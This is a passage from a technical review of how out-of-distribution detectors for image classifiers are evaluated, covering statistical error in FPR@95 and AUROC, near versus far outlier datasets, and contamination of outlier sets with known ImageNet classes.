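A detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the 1% case it catches 80 outliers and raises 495 false alarms, or about six false alarms per catch. That is worthwhile if missing an outlier does more than six times as much harm as an unnecessary check, which may be true for a rare disease but not for a photo-sorting app. If the user needs half the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag only 0.8% of ID inputs while still catching 80% of the outliers. FPR@95 describes the detector only at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it can't be used to check this.

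The calculation also assumes a single detection rate for all outliers. With ODIN's figures at the CIFAR-10 threshold, and 1% of inputs OOD, about 16% of flagged inputs would be OOD if the outliers resembled TinyImageNet and 9% if they resembled SVHN. The user therefore needs to know what kind of outliers to expect as well as how many.

### Error from a limited number of images

A different set of test images would have given a somewhat different result. For FPR@95 at a fixed threshold, the size of this error is easy to derive. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector accepts outlier i and 0 if it flags it, and let p be the probability of acceptance. Since Zᵢ² = Zᵢ, the variance of Zᵢ is p − p², or p(1 − p). FPR@95 is the average of n such values. If the images are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)/n and its standard error is

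SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is largest when the false positive rate p is one half, so with n outliers it never exceeds 1/(2√n). In the invented test, with five outliers and an FPR@95 of 60%, it is 22 percentage points. For the 655 outliers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* it is at most 1.95 points, and Rozumnyi and colleagues give a 95% margin of less than 3.9 points either way.

That is precise enough to support their main claim that their outliers are harder to detect than earlier ones. With the best detector for each dataset, FPR@95 was 16.8 points higher on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* than on the hardest of the other datasets. When they drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other datasets, the results for each dataset had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The gaps between detectors are much smaller. On a ResNet-50, the best of the 21 detectors tested beat the runner-up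 by 2.1 points, or about 14 images.

The formula can make a large dataset look more informative about new kinds of images than it is, because images of the same kind are not independent evidence. The Textures dataset has 5,640 images but only 47 categories, such as "striped", with 120 images each. A detector that accepts one striped surface will probably accept others, so the error in predicting its performance on a new kind of texture is larger than the formula gives for n = 5,640.

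The formula also takes the threshold as given, although researchers estimate it from a limited number of ID images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) measured the resulting error using SVHN as the ID dataset, because it has about 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold meant to flag 10% of ID images, and checked the threshold on all the remaining images. The share flagged varied around 10%, following the Beta distribution that theory predicts.

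For a threshold meant to flag 5%, estimated from m ID images, the standard deviation of the true rate is about √(0.05 × 0.95/m), or 0.22 points when m is 10,000. The effect on FPR@95 can be several times larger. In the invented test, accepting 90%, 95% or 100% of ID images means accepting 40%, 60% or 80% of outliers, so each extra point of ID images costs four points of outliers. If k stands for this ratio, the two errors combine to give approximately

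SE² ≈ p(1 − p)/n + k² × 0.05 × 0.95/m.

With k = 4, estimating the threshold from the 48,365 ID images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* raises the maximum standard error only from 1.95 to 1.99 points. But in a test with 10,000 ID images, 10,000 outliers and an FPR@95 of 60%, sampling the outliers contributes 0.49 points and estimating the threshold contributes 0.87, so collecting more outliers would do little to reduce the total error.

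Novello and colleagues propose a "conformal" AUROC, which raises the estimated false-alarm rates enough to be 99% sure that they aren't too low. On CIFAR-10, with outliers that closely resemble its images, the correction lowered the AUROC of 18 post-hoc methods by 1.0 to 1.9 points. They point out that new methods are often reported as the best by a fraction of a point. But the correction didn't change the order of the 18 methods. A cautious estimate of a detector's performance is useful for certifying a safety system, but it doesn't settle which of two detectors is better.

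### Comparing detectors on the same images

If two detectors face the same images, much of the luck in drawing those images affects both of them. The variance of the difference between their results D₁ and D₂ is

Var(D₁ − D₂) = Var(D₁) + Var(D₂) − 2 Cov(D₁, D₂),

and the covariance is positive when the same images tend to be easy or hard for both. Leaving it out makes a real difference look less certain than it is.

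Whether the lead of 14 images out of 655 could be due to chance depends on how many outliers the detectors disagree on. If they disagree on only 20, with one detector accepting 3 and the other 17, the difference of 2.1 points has a standard error of 0.7 points and is unlikely to be chance. If they disagree on 150, split 68 to 82, the difference is the same but its standard error is 1.9 points, so it could be chance. The published FPR@95 values would be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which applies without the scores for individual images.

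AUROC has no equally simple formula for this, so researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the existing images, with replacement, and recompute the metric. After many repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of results serves as a confidence interval. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses 10,000 repetitions and keeps the ratio of ID to OOD images constant. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses bootstrapping to test whether AUROC differences between post-hoc detectors are significant. In a paired bootstrap, each repetition evaluates both detectors on the same drawn images and records the difference.

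Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, provide an example. They compared their detector with GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities. Their "outliers" were adversarial images, meaning ImageNet photographs altered slightly to make the classifier fail, so the test is about tampering and not new classes. On a Swin-T network, averaged over ten attacks, the results were:

| | AUROC | 95% interval |
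|---|---|---|
| TriScore | 65.90% | 65.61 to 66.18 |
| GEN | 65.46% | 65.19 to 65.76 |
| Difference, paired | 0.44 points | 0.07 to 0.82 |

The paired interval for the difference excludes zero, even though the separate intervals overlap. This is mostly because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Pairing had only a small effect. The margin of error for the difference would have been about 0.40 points if the two results were treated as independent, and pairing reduced it to about 0.38. Pairing would help more with detectors that rank images in nearly the same way.

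The example also shows that a statistically significant difference may matter little in practice. Both detectors are weak. On this network, TriScore has to flag 80% of the normal images to catch 95% of the altered ones.

### Variation between training runs

A bootstrap over images keeps the classifier fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Retraining the same network with new random starting weights and a new image order gives a classifier with similar accuracy but different features and logits. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks independently on ImageNet-1K. All five classified ImageNet well, but their OOD detection results varied widely from network to network for several kinds of score.

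FPR@95 can vary much more between training runs than AUROC. For CIFAR-10, *RankOOD* (2025) lists the MSP with an AUROC of 88.03 ± 0.25% and an FPR@95 of 48.17 ± 3.92%. If the ± figures are standard deviations over training runs, as is customary in such tables, FPR@95 varies about 16 times as much. With temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant and is also part of ODIN, the MSP has an FPR@95 of 50.96 ± 4.32%. The 2.8-point gap between the two scores is smaller than either spread, but both scores can be computed from the same networks, so the right comparison is the difference within each run.

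Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated how much chance affects which method ranks first. They studied tests that divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, which researchers typically repeat up to five times. They ran 1,000 such tests for each of five methods, with new random class divisions and new training runs. Then they repeatedly drew five results per method and ranked the methods by their averages. Temperature scaling, ODIN and OpenMax each had a substantial chance of ranking first. On the Tiny ImageNet dataset, when measured by AUPR-out, every method had a chance above 15%, including plain MSP.

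Only part of that instability comes from the class divisions. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Kirchheim and colleagues held the division fixed and trained 100 times, and the AUROC of the MSP still varied significantly. Similar instability appears outside OOD detection. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for estimating uncertainty in regression, training each on 50 random samples of the data. On one dataset, its analysis found that the best method almost certainly changed between 50 and 200 training examples.

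The claim determines which sources of variation matter. Someone who has one classifier and will never retrain it only needs to know how the scores compare on that network, so estimating the error from sampling test images is enough. A paper that recommends a score for ResNets in general also needs several training runs, because testing one network on more images doesn't show how results vary between runs. It still has to account for the error from sampling images, since more runs on the same test images can't remove it.

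In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a careful example. It trains ten agents independently and repeats the whole procedure for each, including fitting the detector and setting its threshold. It then counts each agent as one observation, however many test episodes the agent produces. To compare two detectors, it uses a sign-flip test. If the detectors were equally good, the difference between them for each agent would be equally likely to have either sign, so the test checks how unusual the observed average difference is compared with the averages from all possible combinations of signs.

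The smallest two-sided p-value a sign-flip test can give with R runs is 2/2ᴿ, which is about 0.002 for ten runs, 0.06 for five and 0.25 for three. The CIFAR-10 benchmark in OpenOOD supplies three trained networks, as *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) describes. A sign-flip test on three networks can't reach the usual 5% level, even if one score did much better on all three. A t-test could, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, which three values can't confirm.

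Cross-validation gets more out of limited data by rotating which part is used for testing. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) adapt it to OOD detection in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*. They split the ID images so that every part contains all the known classes, but keep each OOD class whole within one part. Each round therefore tests on different outlier classes, which addresses the problem of related images. To check the method, they ran a larger set of experiments to find which detectors differed significantly, then measured how well cross-validation recovered those differences. Agreement reached 9.86 out of 10 in the best case. However, the rounds share much of their training data, so they are less informative than the same number of independent runs.

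### Picking the best of many

When many detectors are compared, some will look good by luck. Comparing 21 detectors involves 210 pairs, and if all the detectors were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would still produce about ten false differences on average. The Holm correction, which the reinforcement-learning paper applies to its three planned comparisons, limits such errors by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

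In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report groups of leading scores instead of a single winner. They tested 22 scores on networks trained with five random seeds per setting and ranked the scores within each combination of conditions. They then used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. If so, pairwise tests identified the scores that couldn't be distinguished from the leader.

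The main metric was AUGRC, which measures how errors build up as the classifier accepts more images. On average, the leading group contained 2.5 scores under AUGRC and 4.1 under FPR@95. The AUGRC winner was still in the leading group under FPR@95 in 83% of the 48 cases, so changing the metric mostly added scores to the leading group. This fits with FPR@95 being the noisier measure, although the scores had also been tuned for AUGRC.

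Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't correct their pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. When they applied the Holm correction as a check, every leading group kept its members, but some could gain new ones. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for including a score in a leading group than for excluding one. Scores in the same group may still differ, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. The tests also use ranks, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of ten points.

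Reporting only the best result creates a further bias. Suppose 21 detectors all had a true FPR@95 of 64.4% and were tested on 655 outliers, giving each result a standard error of 1.87 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 21 results would be about 3.5 points too low on average. Detectors tested on the same images have correlated errors, which reduces the bias, to about 1.6 points if the correlation is 0.8.

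Rozumnyi and colleagues' best figure of 64.4% for a conventionally supervised classifier is the lowest result from eight networks with 21 detectors each, so it is probably a little optimistic. This selection bias doesn't weaken their argument that the dataset is hard, because the best result would be worse without it. The bias matters more to someone who adopts the winning combination and expects 64.4% on new images of the same kind. That user could get an unbiased estimate by choosing the detector on one part of the outliers and measuring it on another, ideally with different classes in each part.

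## What makes an outlier dataset near or far?

A detector for CIFAR-10 will probably accept a photograph of a leopard more often than a handwritten 7. Researchers call outliers near-OOD if they closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD if they resemble it only slightly. They disagree about what counts as resemblance, so the same dataset can be near-OOD under one definition and far-OOD under another. Resemblance can mean that the classes are similar, that the images look alike, that the labels are close together in a tree of labels, that a classifier confuses the outliers with the ID data, or that detectors did poorly on the outliers in earlier tests.

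### Appearance and meaning

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, separated near from far datasets by appearance. Its near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while its far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the near datasets are notMNIST (letters in printed fonts) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), because both have a background style similar to that of the digits. This rule groups letters with clothing, even though letters are much closer to digits in meaning. The advantage of the rule is that a detector can't do well on the near datasets just by responding to a change of style.

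Version 1.5 sorts the CIFAR outliers by content. Near-OOD images show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, as the CIFAR images do. Far-OOD images show digits, surface patterns or scenes, which differ from CIFAR in both meaning and low-level statistics. These are the standard groups:

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (both everyday objects and animals) | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns), Places365 (scenes) |
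| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard (classes close to the known ones in a label tree), NINCO (64 hand-checked classes) | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 takes the place of CIFAR-100 and the other datasets stay the same.

The CIFAR groups are defined by image content, so the near group may or may not be harder to detect, and Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the MSP has an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD images and 90.7% on far-OOD images, as expected. On CIFAR-100 the order reverses, with 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, a gap several times larger than the variation between training runs. On the same CIFAR-100 networks, ViM does much better on the far group (75.0% near, 81.7% far), so how hard an outlier is to detect depends on the score as well as on what the image shows.

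### Label trees and confused classifiers

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) measures distance between classes in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The benchmark has an easy and a hard part, and OpenOOD uses the hard part. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't require running a detector. But the tree records how words relate, which doesn't always match how similar their pictures look. *In or Out?* gives the example of "police dog", which is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, although most of its pictures show German shepherds, a known ImageNet-1K class.

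Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues can be used to check whether tree distance predicts difficulty. They tested EVA02-L, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier, with 21 post-hoc scores and reported the best result for each outlier dataset. FPR@95 was nearly the same on SSB-easy (30.0%) and SSB-hard (33.1%). On small samples from which annotators had removed images containing known classes, it was 7.3% on SSB-easy and 24.0% on SSB-hard. Tree distance therefore seems to affect difficulty, but mislabelled outliers had hidden most of the effect.

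Another approach is to use a classifier to select difficult images. ImageNet-O contains ImageNet-21K images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class, so they are hard for a ResNet-50 in particular. Among the 14 older outlier sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, ImageNet-O was the second hardest for a ResNet-50, with a best FPR@95 of 69.2%, but the eighth hardest for EVA02-L, with 18.0%.

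A benchmark by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) sorts ImageNet-21K images into difficulty groups separately for each combination of classifier and score. Zhang and colleagues object that the hardest group for the MSP and the hardest group for ASH then contain different images, which makes the two scores hard to compare. The method is better suited to studying how a single detector's performance drops as its outliers get harder.

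### Sorting outliers by measured difficulty

ImageNet-1K covers so many kinds of object that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which outliers are near in meaning. They instead grouped the datasets by how well detectors did on them, and counted those where detectors did poorly as near.

The new rule reclassified some datasets. For ImageNet, the first version of OpenOOD had classed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD, which left iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. This was unsatisfactory because those two datasets were much easier than Textures for EVA02-L. With the best score for each dataset, the model accepts 1.2% of iNaturalist and 5.8% of OpenImage-O as in-distribution, compared with 21.2% of Textures.

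Sorting datasets by difficulty fixes this but makes the grouping circular. If a dataset is called near because detectors do badly on it, then finding that detectors do worse on near datasets only repeats the definition. Zhang and colleagues list "Near-OOD remains more challenging than far-OOD" among their findings and illustrate it with ImageNet-1K, where the grouping guarantees most of the result. The size of the gap between near and far is still informative, and so is any detector that breaks the pattern. But the gap can't show that similarity to the known classes causes the difficulty, because the datasets weren't grouped by similarity.

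The rule also makes the groups depend on which detectors exist. If a new detector performed well on NINCO, NINCO would have to move to the far group even though its images had not changed. Something similar already happens in the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues, where Textures is harder than NINCO for three of eight classifiers, including EVA02-L (21.2% against 16.9%). Known-class objects in Textures may explain much of this, since EVA02-L accepts only 9.7% of a cleaned sample of the dataset.

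With some scores, the far group as a whole is harder to detect than the near group. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of the benchmark with the same outliers, RankFeat has an AUROC of 56.9% on the near group and 38.2% on the far group. The far-group result is worse than guessing, which means RankFeat tends to rate these far-OOD images as more familiar than the ID images.

### Clues left by resizing

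An outlier dataset can also be easy to detect because of how its images were prepared. Researchers have to shrink larger photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to test them on a CIFAR classifier. Many papers used the copies of LSUN, a collection of scenes, and TinyImageNet that Liang and colleagues resized for their ODIN experiments. Zhang and colleagues exclude these copies because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

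Shrinking an image can create such artefacts if it keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Suppose a row of 224 pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1). Keeping every seventh pixel gives 32 pixels that still alternate between 0 and 1, so fine detail becomes a coarse, high-contrast pattern. Averaging each block of seven pixels instead gives values that alternate between 0.43 and 0.57, which is an almost even grey. A program that measured only the contrast between neighbouring pixels could distinguish the two versions without any information about their subject.

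"Trivial" here means that a score can detect the images through a shortcut, though not every score does. The MSP still accepted 40.8% of the resized TinyImageNet images on Liang and colleagues' DenseNet. But a score that does well on these images may be responding to the resizing rather than to the new classes, so ODIN's large improvement over the MSP on them may reflect the resizing too.

OpenOOD keeps the original TinyImageNet in its near group, so two papers that both report results on "TinyImageNet" may have used different images. The faulty copies remained in circulation for years, and Zhang and colleagues note that the pytorch-ood library still included them as of May 2023.

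### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Even carefully resized outliers usually come from a different source than the ID images, and a detector may respond to that difference. To reduce this problem, Rozumnyi and colleagues took the outliers for *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) from ImageNet's own validation set.

The candidate outliers came from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and left 2,597 images without any of the 1,000 classes. Two trained annotators judged each of these images independently. For each image, they had a description by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, the known classes that looked most similar, and the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label. An image counted as an outlier only if they could name the object, the name lay outside the 1,000 classes, and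 no object from those classes was visible. When the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three had to agree.

Of the 2,597 images, 655 passed, 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. ReImageNet had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing no ImageNet class, but only 205 of those passed. The 655 outliers cover 522 concepts. Many are closely related to the class in their original label, such as a concert tuba labeled "French horn". Others are only loosely related, such as a hexagonal pattern labeled "honeycomb".

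EVA02-L accepts far more of these images than of the usual outliers:

| Outlier dataset | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Images | Lowest FPR@95 | Score that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | Far | 17,632 | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | Near | 5,879 | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | 33.1% | ViM |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | None | 655 | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score computed after scaling every feature vector to length one.

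*Fi-ImageNet-1k* is harder than its closest rival, IN1k-OOD (50,000 ImageNet-21K images), by both FPR@95 and AUROC for seven of the eight classifiers in the main comparison. For the eighth, EVA02-L, the harder set depends on the metric. Its FPR@95 is much lower on IN1k-OOD, at 48.2%, but its best AUROC is slightly worse there (83.3% against 84.2% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*).

The annotations also allow a less circular test of whether similar classes are harder to detect, because the annotators marked 358 of the outliers as close relatives of their original ImageNet class without using any detector's results. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names, using a version of the MSP for such models. On average, the models accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other outliers, so similarity of meaning made detection harder,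 though the other outliers were hard to detect too.

However, when one of these models, SigLIP2-g, received the correct names of all 522 outlier concepts as alternatives to the known classes, it accepted only 6.0% of the outliers. This shows that most of the images are not too ambiguous to classify, and that the model's features contain enough information to separate them from the known classes. The method can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing the outliers in advance.

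The dataset's small size is a minor problem for broad comparisons. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 655-image subsets from the older datasets, and the 21 scores ranked in nearly the same order on these subsets as on the full datasets, with average rank correlations of at least 0.95. But the dataset averages only 1.25 images per concept, too few to show how well a detector handles a particular concept, such as tubas.

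The way the images were selected limits the dataset more. Every image had already passed a human check as a member of a known class, so the dataset represents lookalikes that fooled people during the building of ImageNet, not the mixture of things that a camera in a factory or a hospital would record. Animals make up 58% of the dataset, and it excludes the blurred and puzzling images that a real system might often receive, because annotators had to be able to name the object.

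ImageNet's training images came from the same collection process and probably contain similar labelling mistakes. A classifier may therefore have learned from mislabelled examples to classify concert tubas as French horns. If so, part of the 65.0% would reflect errors in the training labels, which a post-hoc score is unlikely to correct.

### Far outliers that detectors miss

An all-black image is about as far from ImageNet's classes as an image can be, yet some of the strongest detectors classify it as in-distribution. *In or Out?* tests for this with 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images, which it calls unit tests after the small checks programmers run on their code. Each set contains one kind of image, such as plain black, plain white or a random single colour. A detector fails a test if its FPR@95 is above 10%, though users can choose a different limit. A good detector should fail none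 of the tests.

ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. For example, on a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. A score can do well on natural photographs and still fail these tests. On a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM's FPR@95 on NINCO was almost 20 points lower than the MSP's, but ViM accepted every white image, while the MSP accepted none.

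These failures can occur because an image that looks nothing like the training data to a person can still produce features close to those of the training images. They also matter in practice, since a covered lens or broken camera can produce a black frame.

Tests have to be specific to find such weaknesses. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 2.8% of images in assorted single colours but 100% of black ones. However, 400 black images are nearly identical, and in the published examples detectors accepted either all of them or none. This is a good reason to count failed tests separately, as *In or Out?* does, instead of averaging the results with those for natural photographs.

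### What an average conceals

OpenOOD v1.5 summarises each group by averaging the AUROC over its datasets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which has eight times as many images. Weighting by the number of images instead can change the result. For example, EVA02-L's best FPR@95 figures on the two datasets have a simple average of 25.0% but a weighted average of 31.4%. Mahalanobis++ achieved the best figure on NINCO and ViM the best on SSB-hard, so neither average describes a single detector.

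Datasets in the same group may also pose different problems. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combined Mahalanobis scores from four stages of a ResNet and chose each stage's weight using one outlier dataset at a time. SSB-hard and NINCO led to different weights, even though both are near-OOD for the same classifier. A detector tuned on one of them may therefore rely on the wrong stages for the other.

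Results vary even more between classes. These are the FPR@95 figures that *In or Out?* reports for two scores on the same ViT:

| NINCO class | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 97.8% | 75.8% |
| Donuts | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| High heels | 79.8% | 40.4% |
| Caracal (a wild cat) | 53.0% | 82.0% |
| Mean over all 64 classes | 27.5% | 32.6% |

The Mahalanobis score has a better mean than ViM, but ViM is the better choice for someone who mainly expects high heels. The Mahalanobis detector also misses nearly every fur seal, which can't be seen from its mean. The seals are recognisable, since a ViT trained on the longer class list of ImageNet-21K identified 92% of them as fur seals. The ImageNet-1K classifier has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, and it often mistakes the seals for sea lions.

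If F_c is the share of class c that a detector accepts, and w_c is the share of future outliers that will belong to class c, the overall share accepted is

F = Σ_c w_c F_c.

The plain mean over NINCO's classes sets every w_c to 1/64. Hardly any application would have that mixture, and *In or Out?* points out that users often can't model the future mixture. It therefore recommends publishing both the distribution of results over classes and the result for every class, so that readers can look up the outliers they care about.

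The distribution can show where an improvement comes from. On the same ViT, the maximum logit has a mean FPR@95 of 37.8%, compared with 51.9% for the MSP. Most of this gain comes from classes that were already easier, and the two scores do about equally badly on the hardest classes. Switching to the maximum logit would therefore help little with close lookalikes.

The largest F_c is an upper limit on F for every mixture of the tested classes, whatever the weights w_c are. A user who can't predict the mixture, or who faces an adversary able to choose it, needs that limit more than the mean. By this measure, ViM is slightly better than the Mahalanobis score on the ViT (93.0% against 97.8%), although its mean is worse.

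A worst-case figure on NINCO tends to be too high because it is the highest of 64 noisy results. With about 92 images per class, the standard error for a single class can reach 5 points. Adding classes can only raise the maximum, so worst cases are comparable only between detectors tested on the same list. The figure also doesn't cover classes outside that list, so a detector could do well on all 64 NINCO classes and still accept every black image.

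## Do the outlier datasets contain known classes?

A test of OOD detection assumes that no image in the outlier dataset contains an object from a known class, even in the background. Few common outlier datasets meet this condition when ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset, because its 1,000 classes cover so many everyday objects, animals and landscapes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) hand-checked about 400 random images from each of the common outlier datasets.

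| Outlier dataset | Contents | Share of images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene, chosen as absent from ImageNet-1K | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi, chosen as absent from ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones | 41.6% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

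The easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark is more contaminated with known classes than the hard half, at 53.4%. The two least contaminated datasets are OpenImage-O, for which people judged each image, and a dataset of a narrow selection of plants.

With samples of this size, each share could be off by up to five points. The shares also leave out images that Bitterwolf and colleagues couldn't decide on. They put these at no more than 6.7% of any sample, but the share was probably higher for SSB-hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues list 208 clean images from that sample of 400, so a contaminated share of 41.6% implies about 148 images with a known class and 44 undecided ones, or 11% of the sample. Between 37% and 48% of the sample is contaminated, depending on whether the undecided images count as clean or contaminated.

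### Overlapping names and background objects

One of the two ways known classes get into outlier datasets is what Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination, where a whole category of the outlier dataset coincides with a known class or falls inside one. For example, Places has a category "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit the known class "mushroom". Datasets drawn from ImageNet-21K are especially prone to this problem because its categories include both general and specific terms. Removing the 1,000 known categories by name still leaves "organ pipe" and "king vulture" in the outlier set, even though "organ" and "vulture" are known classes.

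Incidental contamination occurs when an image from a new category also shows something from a known class. For example, a photograph of the sky may include an airplane, a table knife may lie next to a plate, or the stripes in an image from the "striped" category of Textures may belong to a zebra.

Deleting categories that match known classes doesn't remove images in other categories that happen to show a known class. Wang and colleagues, who proposed ViM, had already dropped four of the 47 categories in Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because they matched known classes. In the remaining 43, 20.0% of the images still showed a known class, so most of the contamination in Textures was incidental. Finding it requires checking every image, which a program could do only if it could already recognise known objects reliably in difficult pictures. That ability is much of what the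 test is supposed to measure.

### A penalty for recognising oranges

Contamination can make a better classifier look worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that isn't among the known classes, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is a known class. A ViT recognises the oranges and gives that class a probability above the 38% threshold, so the detector accepts the image. The benchmark counts this as a false positive because the dataset labels the image an outlier.

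A ResNet-50 with the same 38% threshold does worse on the same picture, missing the oranges and predicting "squirrel monkey". The probability of that prediction is below the threshold, so the detector flags the image as an outlier and the benchmark counts the decision as correct.

Whether the ViT was correct to accept the picture depends on the detector's purpose. Accepting it is correct if an outlier must contain no known object. Someone who wants to be alerted to new animals would prefer the detector to flag it, although the ResNet-50 would have done so only because it failed to recognise anything in the picture.

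### How contamination changes FPR@95

Let c be the share of the outlier dataset that is really ID, and let t be the share of genuine outliers that the detector accepts at the 95% threshold. If the detector also accepts 95% of the known-class images hidden among the outliers, the measured value is

FPR@95 = 0.95c + (1 − c)t.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 supposed outliers contains 400 images of known classes, and a detector accepts 20% of genuine outliers. It accepts 380 of the 400 known-class images and 120 of the 600 genuine outliers, so its measured FPR@95 is 50% instead of 20%. A second detector that accepts only 10% of genuine outliers gets 44%. The gap between the two shrinks from ten points to six because they differ only on the genuine outliers, which make up 60% of the dataset. Even a perfect detector, which accepts no genuine outliers, would score 38%.

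The results in *In or Out?* make it possible to check this against real images. The sample from Species contained 228 images with a known class and 172 without. The published percentages for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K correspond to these counts:

| Images from Species | Number | Accepted by MSP | Accepted by Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a known class | 228 | 195 (86%) | 170 (75%) |
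| Without a known class | 172 | 70 (41%) | 28 (16%) |
| All | 400 | 265 (66%) | 198 (50%) |

The Mahalanobis detector supposedly made 198 mistakes, but 170 of those images did show a known class, so its true FPR@95 was 16% rather than 50%.

However, neither detector accepted 95% of the known-class images. These pictures differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the known object may be small or partly hidden, so detectors flag more of them than the formula assumes. The more general form replaces 0.95 with a, the share of these images that the detector actually accepts:

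FPR@95 = ac + (1 − c)t.

Because a varies between detectors, contamination can distort a comparison as well as dilute it. In the full Species sample, Mahalanobis accepted 67 fewer images than the MSP. Of that difference, 42 images come from better detection of genuine outliers, and 25 come from flagging more images that show known classes, which the benchmark wrongly counts as correct. The measured lead of 17 points therefore understates the 24-point lead on clean images, and more than a third of the measured lead comes from flagging known classes.

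The same calculation suggests that, at least on Species, contamination hurts better classifiers mainly by adding images that all the classifiers accept at similar rates, rather than in the way the oranges example illustrates. When paired with the MSP, XCiT-M, a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, accepted 88% of the known-class images and the ViT accepted 86%. The ViT accepted only 41% of the genuine outliers, compared with 69% for XCiT-M. Adding the 228 known-class images cut the ViT's lead from 28.5 points to 13.5.

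### How NINCO avoids known classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. They began with categories from existing collections and websites, including 35 from Species, and used dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to check that each category was outside ImageNet-1K.

Then they looked at every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. It is hard to keep 1,000 classes in mind, so they displayed the five known classes that a ViT ranked as most likely for each image. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible, if they couldn't tell whether one was, or if the new object was missing. The last rule excluded many wildlife images that showed only tracks or remains.

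An ImageNet class often has several names that don't mean quite the same thing. For example, one class is called both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", but the second name covers only the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first. NINCO includes an image only if it fits none of the names of any known class, which excludes Sumatran orangutans. In the survey of older datasets, images that fit only some of a class's names counted as undecided, so they don't inflate the contamination figures.

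Several of these choices are open to dispute:

- **Fine distinctions.** Northern elephant seals count as outliers because they are not sea lions, which, unlike elephant seals, have external ears. Biologists would agree, but the people who labelled ImageNet's training photographs may not have been so careful. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, avoided such cases by excluding all living things from their own outlier dataset. They also point to pairs that people can hardly tell apart in photographs, such as a violin and a viola.
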